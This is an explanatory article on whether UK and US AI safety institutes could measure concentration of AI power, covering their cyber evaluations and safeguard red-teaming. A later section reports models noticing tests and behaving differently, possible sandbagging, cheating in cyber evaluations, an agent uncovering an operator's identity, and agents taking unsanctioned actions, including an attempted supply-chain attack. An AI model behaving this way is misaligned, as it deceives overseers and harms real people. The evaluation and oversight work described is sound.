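# Can AI safety institutes measure the concentration of AI power?

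## What are AI safety institutes, and what is concentration of AI power?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Concentration of AI power is a separate concern. AI could help a few companies, officials or states gain so much control that nobody can effectively oppose them. Few organisations monitor this risk, and the institutes seem like natural candidates because they know AI models better than any other part of government. But their experience is in measuring models, and it is an open question how useful that is for measuring people, firms and governments, as monitoring concentrated power requires.

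### The British and American institutes

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), NIST created it after President Biden's executive order on AI, and it worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign partners on ways of testing models. President Trump revoked that order within hours of taking office in January 2025, ending a requirement that companies share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons,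 to look for malign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

CAISI got its third name in the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. CAISSI still tests the same systems.

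Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, unlike a regulator, has no separate legal identity. According to its website, it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public compute (the specialised computing capacity used to train and run AI models). Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The research areas it gives as examples include cyber attacks, the strength of safeguards, whether AI systems behave as intended, how they might sway people's views, how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors, and ways to oversee and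 control the behaviour of AI systems. These examples do not include who owns those systems or who gains power through them.

The American centre is far smaller. An opinion column in Mint in September 2026 compared the £66 million with the $10 million a year that the US body gets, and said the British government had granted AISI £240 million in 2025. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, says AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two estimates probably count different funding, but by either one, the country that builds most of the leading models spends much less than Britain on testing them.

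Other governments have since founded institutes, and a network connects them. Its current name, according to NIST's news items, is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which no longer includes "safety" either.

### Testing by agreement

AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, test AI models by agreement with developers. A developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release, the institute tests its capabilities and safeguards, and the developer decides how to respond to the findings. Neither institute can keep a model off the market until its developer shows it is safe, as a medicines regulator can with a drug, and most of their counterparts abroad cannot either. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that CAISI signed such agreements with Google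 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and had renegotiated its earlier ones to suit the Commerce Secretary's directives. Transformer noted that in May the Commerce Department removed the section about the new agreements from its website without saying why.

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The same section states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. CAISSI, the civilian centre, leads unclassified evaluations, so it does only part of American model testing.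 It also has no statute of its own, though a House committee was advancing a bill to put it into law in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate bill, introduced on 10 November, would make reviews before release compulsory but assign them to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

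### The American centre in November 2026

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) described a centre with no permanent director. The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how AI systems performed in its tests, and Congress had begun to ask why in August. Transformer had already reported that the administration halted publication in June, though two of its sources said testing continued.

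The third finding concerns who the staff answer to. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report to a White House office, and that this connection was new and informal. This fits CNA's earlier article *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information on 12 October. It described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, which is plausible given its budget of $10 million a year.

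The Associated Press's phrase "stopped publishing its research" is a little too broad. The centre has stopped publishing verdicts on named models, but other work continues. On 16 October, it issued ten voluntary practices for companies with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They cover incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) break out of their limits during training or testing. According to the National Law Review's summary, the practices include giving agents as little access as possible, keeping logs they cannot tamper with, and not restarting until containment is verified. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that on 28 October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks made through a partnership with the centre.

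The centre's web page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. It is unclear whether the halt came late in June or did not cover Chinese models. The administration also declined to give key documents on its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

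### What concentration of power means

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs slightly adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power. They define it as the ability of an actor, which can be a person, a company, an office of state or a country, to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. An actor's power therefore always depends on what others can do. A company may own the best model in the world and still have modest power in this sense if its customers can leave and a court can overrule it.

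They call a concentration of power extreme and driven by AI when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor can meet the first condition through exclusive access to software or chips, or by combining a widely available model with something that others lack. For example, a government with a large security apparatus gets more out of a system for sifting phone records than a citizen running the same system on a laptop. The third condition is based on how rulers have lost power in the past. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives, and any of these people could refuse or rebel. If loyal AI systems did their work,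 that check would weaken. Ordinary people have also had some hold over those who govern them through their labour, spending and military service, and that would weaken too if AI systems replaced them.

Nothing today meets the full definition. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but its *Extreme power concentration* reports that no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company as much as 1%. It also reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. It grants that power might stay distributed by default, for instance if many firms end up with equally good models. A monitor that detected only the extreme case would be useless, because by definition that case cannot be undone. A useful monitor would have to detect earlier and smaller shifts through indicators, which are observable quantities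 that serve as signs of something nobody can observe directly.

The relevant indicators depend on whether the concentration is economic or political. Economic concentration means that a few firms, or their owners, hold the chips, the models, the customers or the income. For example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs. Political concentration means that a few people can direct the state, or can escape the courts, elections and officials that would normally restrain them. Either can exist without the other. Three firms may dominate a market in a country whose competition authority could break them up, and an unaccountable ruler may buy from a dozen competing suppliers.

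Economic and political concentration can also reinforce each other, which is the source of much of the worry. According to 80,000 Hours, governments now have a selfish reason to look after their people, since healthy and contented workers pay more tax. If automation shifted most government revenue onto a few AI companies, that reason would fade and the companies would gain influence over the state. Someone who has seized a government can also more easily amass wealth and control what people hear. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these dynamics matters most. Economic concentration shows up in accounts, contracts and sales, while political concentration shows up in chains of command and in whether judges' orders are obeyed. A monitor would need to measure both, because a reassuring result on one is no evidence about the other.

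### A model and the people who use it

An evaluation describes a model. Its result is roughly the share of tasks the model completed, or of requests it refused, with a given set of tools and a given amount of effort by the testers. A power monitor would have to describe actors and the relations between them, such as who controls the model, whom they can use it against, and who could make them stop.

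Suppose two countries use the same model to read police files and suggest whom to investigate. In one, the law limits which files the police may use, a parliamentary committee inspects the logs, and anyone on the resulting list can go to court. In the other, a single office in the presidential palace chooses the files, sees the names and gives the orders, and no one outside that office knows the system exists. An institute that tested the model for each country would find the same accuracy, weaknesses and refusals, because the test would not cover who controls the system or what legal limits and oversight apply to it.

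The October incident guidance shows how easily a focus on models leaves this out. An event counts as an "SI control incident", the guidance's central term, only if an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions. That is a sensible way to define a loss of control over AI, but the palace office in the example gets exactly what it asked for, so its system could run for years without an incident.

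A 2026 case from a democracy illustrates the same point. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The centre seems to have tested Mythos or Fable only days before the block, but Transformer reports that its work had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. Even the best evaluation of the models would not have covered that struggle, which is what someone studying power would want recorded.

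The line between models and actors is not absolute. Someone could train a model to secretly serve its maker's interests, which would be a fact about both the model and power. The American mandate also covers some questions about actors. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* includes assessments of how widely people adopt foreign AI systems and of the state of international competition, though these concern rival countries, not who holds power at home.

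### What transfer would involve

An institute's expertise would transfer to monitoring power only if it helped with three parts of that job, one of which is handling data. An evaluator largely produces its own data by running the model and keeping the transcripts, and it can repeat a test if the result looks odd. Data about power comes from records kept by others, such as chip sales, cloud contracts, police purchases and ownership registers, and a monitor can't repeat a purchase to check an odd record. The institute's skill in designing tests would therefore also have to help it judge incomplete records that someone else compiled for another purpose.

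Voluntary agreements have worked for model testing partly because developers benefit when skilled outsiders find faults before the public does. But a cloud company gains little by revealing its largest customers, and a ministry gains nothing by revealing whom it watches. To measure the concentration of power, an institute would probably need a legal right to compel companies and public bodies to hand over data. It would also need enough independence to report on its own government. If CAISI's staff report to the White House, their test of a private company's model may still be sound, but their report on the concentration of power in Washington would be edited by the people it was about.

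It is unclear how far an institute's machine-learning engineers and security specialists could do the work that economists, competition lawyers, forensic accountants and scholars of government do now. Institute staff could at least tell whether an AI system described in a procurement file can do what the vendor claims.

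## What do the institutes measure now, and how?

Institute staff can judge a vendor's claims because they have spent three years testing models, nearly always to find out how dangerous the models could be. AISI has described its methods in some detail, so its work shows most clearly what the institutes measure and what they need in order to measure it.

### The six risk domains

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) sets out six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce.

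For cyber misuse, AISI counts the attack tasks that a model completes without help. It had more than 80 automated tasks when it wrote the agenda and 96 by the summer of 2026. In what AISI calls expert probing, specialists in hacking and AI work with the model and record how little human help it needs to finish a task.

Dual-use science covers knowledge, mostly in chemistry and biology, that is useful for research but could also be used to cause harm. The agenda gives no details of this work, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, outlines it. AISI tests models on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Human specialists scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and AISI reports each model's score relative to theirs. AISI also has models write laboratory instructions, which other models mark out of ten. A mark below five means the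 instructions lack something essential. To check the marking, AISI tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

Some tests in this domain also measure people. Non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable set than non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that just over half of the AI group did, a success rate about 2.7 times as high.

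To test for criminal misuse, AISI sends a model many rewordings of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement. A second model classifies each answer as a refusal, unsubstantial help or substantial help, and the result is the share of answers in each class. AISI concedes that these tests use only text and a single exchange, and measure only whether a model complies.

AISI's autonomous systems team breaks a dangerous action, such as a model copying itself to other computers, into the skills it requires and tests each one on mock websites and networks. On eleven such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. The team also plans to measure propensity, or what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave.

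AISI's research on human influence mostly measures how volunteers' opinions or judgement change when they talk with a model, as in its persuasion studies. The agenda also mentions subtle influence "for commercial or political ends", which hints that someone behind the model may have something to gain, but the studies don't examine who benefits from the influence.

Societal resilience is the domain closest to monitoring power. AISI planned to use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI. But the risks it listed are over-reliance on AI, instability when many AI agents interact, unreliable outputs that harm health, labour market disruption, the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and large volumes of AI-generated content. Someone could gain a great deal of control over others without causing any of these problems.

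### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

A cyber evaluation begins with a threat scenario. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, to identify ways in which AI could contribute to serious damage, such as an attack on essential infrastructure. It then lists the abilities a model would need and the expertise its user would need. The tests cover only the dangers included in these scenarios.

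AISI then builds two main kinds of task. In a narrow task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts a subset of 70 tasks by the experience a human would need: 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years of experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

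The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The best known is The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones. It ends with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

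The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A bare model only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and use security tools. The quality of the scaffold affects the score. After two weeks of improvements to one scaffold, AISI raised a leading model's success rate on its cyber development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used to reach a 25% success rate. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit for a test's computing budget.) In 2026, AISI tested the strongest closed models with the developers' safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the models can do.

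A score of 40% means little until you know how hard the tasks are for people. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. The figure for The Last Ones, about 20 hours of expert work, is also an estimate.

Models can behave differently each time, so testers repeat every task. The Trends Report used ten repeats per task unless it stated otherwise, and the 2026 comparisons of narrow tasks mostly used five. On the ranges, AISI now usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

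Scoring narrow tasks is simple: the score is the average success rate. On a range, testers count the steps completed as well as full completions, so that a model which fails at step 30 does not look the same as one which fails at step 3. AISI also calculates a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks like those in its suite. It then fits an exponential curve through the best models over time:

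H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. AISI put d at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 with the first estimate and about 5.9 with the second, so a modest revision of d makes a large difference to what a government should prepare for.

The estimates are uncertain because they rest on few tasks and few models. For average scores, AISI takes the standard deviation s of the success rates on n tasks and reports s/√n as the standard error. If s is 0.4, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 70 tasks and about 14 with only the 8 expert tasks. For time horizons, AISI redraws its tasks and runs at random a thousand times and recalculates the horizon each time to get a range. To check whether one model drove the trend, it also left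 out each model in turn, and the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The last step is reporting the results. Until December 2025, AISI shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI leaves the details of high-risk tasks out of its public accounts. The Trends Report also omits the names of models and companies, so readers can see how fast the best AI is improving but not who makes it.

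### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Trends Report drew on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later the best completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. Models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from below 5% to above 40% by the middle of that year. But models still did poorly on long attacks. On one cyber range with nine flags, AISI showed results for the first three, and models rarely captured the second or third.

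That finding held for about four months. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI next built a harder range, Zero Energy.

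| Simulated network | Model | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | 6 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | 3 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11, plus one cut short | 11 |
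| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

With only ten attempts, a gap as wide as 3 against 6 on The Last Ones would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at it. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, where the first version had failed, and that is stronger evidence of improvement.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Chance cannot explain these results. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of its research section. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no route that its designers left open on purpose. AISI and the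 security company SpecterOps took five months to build it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete way through, and that AISI had not expected any public model to solve it in 2026.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The figure of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is for the fastest run.

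AISI describes these results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could all help them. That is probably right about their underlying ability, but some test conditions made the task easier. A faulty router setting, which AISI's checks had missed, let the models reach internal machines from their starting point, though without any passwords. Nobody was defending the network, and a standard Windows password protection was off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British ones unaided.

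### Testing safeguards

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate systems that check for harmful answers, and ban some users. AISI's experts test these safeguards by posing as attackers and measuring how many hours of work they need to find an approach that reliably gets forbidden answers across a range of requests.

AISI tested the safeguards of two systems, released six months apart, against requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the second's. By then, they had defeated the safeguards of every system they had tested.

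The fortyfold rise shows what a determined developer can achieve, but it compares only two systems in one of the best-defended categories of misuse. AISI found that the safeguards on some recent systems remained easy to defeat and that protection against other kinds of misuse was usually weaker. It also found open-weight models especially hard to protect, because their developers cannot control or repair copies that others have downloaded. The timings also depend on the testers' skill and on which weaknesses are already public.

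In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well AI systems resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. Unlike capability tests, safeguard tests therefore provide evidence about a company's conduct as well as its model.

### The American centre and the international network

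CAISI, the American centre, addresses similar questions in its recent public evaluations but pays more attention to the gap between countries. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) judged the Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The model's results on safeguards and security were mixed. AISI's study of open-weight models also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. That agreement is reassuring, though the two institutes work closely together and may make the same mistakes.

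On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. By then four closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models achieved on 20 of the flaws on average.

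Both evaluations cover Chinese models and came out after the reported June halt, so the halt seems to have applied mainly to verdicts on American models.

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations that jointly estimates how hard the questions are and how able the test-takers are. A gain of 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's score had a wide margin of error because it came from a single set of tasks.

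The international network of institutes works mainly on testing methods. AISI lists a joint exercise from July 2025 in which members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul to continue work on good evaluation practice and open questions in measurement.

### Where the tests fall short

AISI's narrow cyber tasks have become too easy for the best models. When AISI tried removing its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit so that it could compare models over time, accepting that the results understate what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Testers call this saturation. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, a test no longer shows which model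 is better or how fast they are improving. Harder tests are slow to build, and AISI spent five months on one of them, Zero Energy.

Any published score also depends on how many tokens the model was allowed to use. AISI gives models more tokens on its ranges than on narrow tasks, and models on the ranges are still making progress at 100 million tokens. A higher cap can change which tasks a model solves and how fast the whole field appears to advance.

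Models can also recognise that they are in a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search would miss a model that kept such reasoning out of its written notes. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment, and despite countermeasures the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may reflect shortcuts as well as skill.

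Tests can also affect the outside world. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an examination of why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. By then AISI had tightened the security of its test systems, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

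The largest gap is between test conditions and actual use. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and even Zero Energy has no security team, cloud services or real users. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that cyber tests should include active defenders. AISI planned in April to include them, and adds that cost, speed and the difficulty of fitting a model into an existing system affect what it achieves outside the laboratory. The model's score leaves out these obstacles because they depend on the organisation using it.

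### What goes into a test

The institutes need four main inputs: access to models, task suites, expert testers and compute.

Under its voluntary agreements with developers, AISI can usually send requests to a particular version of a model, sometimes one with weaker safeguards than the public version. According to Diario TI, AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. AISI often cannot retrain a model to see what else it might do. The access it gets includes no information about the developer's shareholders, customers or contracts.

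The institutes' access also doesn't cover what companies do with models in private. Inc. Russia reported that AISI's leaders warned the prime minister, in a letter made public on 30 November, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some may never reach the market. Much of the data on how far AI already automates the companies' research comes from the companies' own estimates. This is a serious gap for anyone monitoring power, because a company that keeps its best model to itself has an advantage that no customer or rival can buy.

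Task suites consist of problems, correct answers and marking rules. They are based on threat scenarios, so they describe possible attacks and the skills those attacks would require. AISI cannot use its 96 narrow cyber tasks to find out which police force, bank or army has bought a model.

Expert testers include security specialists, biologists, and people who time themselves on tasks to provide human baselines. They contribute knowledge of how hard a task is and whether an answer would work. An AISI biologist can tell whether laboratory instructions are sound, but would have no special insight into whether a cloud company's largest customer is a front for a government.

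The institutes record compute as tokens and prices. AISI calculated from the advertised price that a full run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. This figure measures what the institute spent on a test, not how many chips Anthropic uses, who owns the data centre they are in, or what share of the world's AI traffic passes through it.

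## What can a model test say about who holds power?

Two years before the first institutes opened, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure who controls AI as well as what it can do. They pointed out that governments managed the economy with regular figures such as the inflation rate, but learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to keep repeating the measurements so that changes would show.

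Most of the proposal's suggestions concern the technology itself, such as tracking benchmark scores or checking face recognition systems for bias. But one of its pilot projects would monitor what share of AI's main inputs (skilled people, compute and data) different actors control, so that policymakers would know whom to regulate and where to intervene. The institutes have since taken up the testing part of the proposal, but AISI's six risk domains include nothing like the project on inputs.

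Whittlestone and Clark imagined that, outside security matters, governments would study only what was on sale and ask companies for no more information than an ordinary customer could get. A customer can test a model but can't find out how many chips its developer has or who else has bought it. That limit suits capability tests, but it makes each developer's share of inputs such as chips very hard to measure.

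### What a power monitor would track

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, starts by defining power as a relation in which what one actor wants changes what another does, in the direction the first wants. On this definition, a company has power over particular others rather than a single total amount of power. The paper therefore describes power pair by pair, and proposes recording six dimensions for each pair, mostly taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The table applies these dimensions to an invented case in which a tax authority uses an AI company's model to choose whom to audit.

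| Dimension | What it covers | The company's power over the tax authority |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company could draw on | A strong model, chips, money |
| Means | Ways of using them | Threatening to end the service, raising prices, lobbying ministers |
| Scope | Actions it can affect | Which software the authority buys, which taxpayers it audits |
| Degree | How far it changes the probability of each action | How much likelier the authority is to renew the contract because of the threat |
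| Cost to the company | What using its power costs it | Fees it would lose by withdrawing |
| Cost to the authority | What giving in or refusing costs | Time and money needed to switch to another model |

Another dimension of power is domain, the number and importance of the actors over whom the company has power. It is measured by counting the pairs of company and actor.

Kim and colleagues would start with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They would publish a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors and a written report. They leave the choice of indicators to a later process based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because a campaigner from a small charity might otherwise defer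 to a professor or an executive. Their paper presents a design but no data, and they have completed the first of the ten steps that the OECD's handbook on composite indices recommends, which is to develop the theory.

Kim and colleagues' first impression is that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of highly capable models. All three are changes in the bases of power, which they describe as inert until someone uses them. Cheaper hardware and widely available models should also help universities and charities. The impression may well be right, but it shows how easily people infer power from resources, because resources are the easiest thing to find figures on.

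Another set of metrics comes from researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles, without anyone having to seize power. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. They also want tests of how well models can sway emotions, write persuasively or invent ideologies. For politics, they would track the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes, and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people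 can still understand it.

These metrics overlap only partly with the concentration of power, because most of them concern influence that passes from people to machines, whoever owns the machines. A country in which one family owned every large company and employed only humans would score well on most of them. Some are also imprecise or hard to measure. Tax codes were long before anyone used AI to write them, and few firms record which of their decisions an AI system effectively made. Only the tests of emotional and persuasive ability are model evaluations. The rest would need data from sources such as national accounts, company records and studies of government.

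### From a concept to a number

Measuring anything abstract involves four parts: a concept, a definition that makes it precise, an indicator that someone can observe, and data. The measurement is valid to the extent that each part matches the one before it. For example, poverty might be defined as lacking the means for a decent life, with the share of households below 60% of the median income as the indicator and survey answers as the data. If people misreport their income, the data don't match the indicator, and a better survey would fix the problem. But a better survey would still count a retired couple with little income and a large fortune as poor, because the indicator doesn't match the definition.

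Suppose a monitor adopted Stead and Hobbs's definition of power, the ability to secure favoured outcomes even when others resist, and used the score of a company's best model on AISI's cyber tasks as its indicator. The link between the indicator and the data is fairly strong because AISI runs its tests carefully, but the indicator does not measure power as defined. The definition concerns at least two parties, one of whom may resist, while the test involves a model and a small, self-contained system. In Dahl's terms, the score describes part of one actor's bases of power and none of the other dimensions.

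More careful testing can't repair this. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias (for example, because questions leaked into the training data), ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity as a test of models, which falls as models outgrow its questions. The institutes work to raise B and reduce ξ. Even if they succeeded completely, s would equal q, which describes the model and not its developer.

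The link between the concept and the definition is also open to dispute. Kim and colleagues recall that the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, and later Steven Lukes, objected to Dahl that an actor can also exercise power by keeping a question off the agenda, or by shaping what people want so that nobody thinks of resisting. Kim and colleagues limit their index to power that someone exercises and leave out capacities that an actor holds but may never use. Those unused capacities matter a great deal to a monitor that has to give early warning. Model tests do measure them, which is the best reason to think the tests could contribute something, provided the monitor knows enough about who holds the model.

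### How quickly a capability spreads

If only one company can supply a capability, the tax authority in the example has little choice but to accept its terms. AISI's comparison of closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks measures how long such exclusivity lasts. For each open-weight model, AISI finds closed models with similar results and counts the months between the release dates. In mid-2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

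The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The higher one comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, which put it five months behind. But on The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

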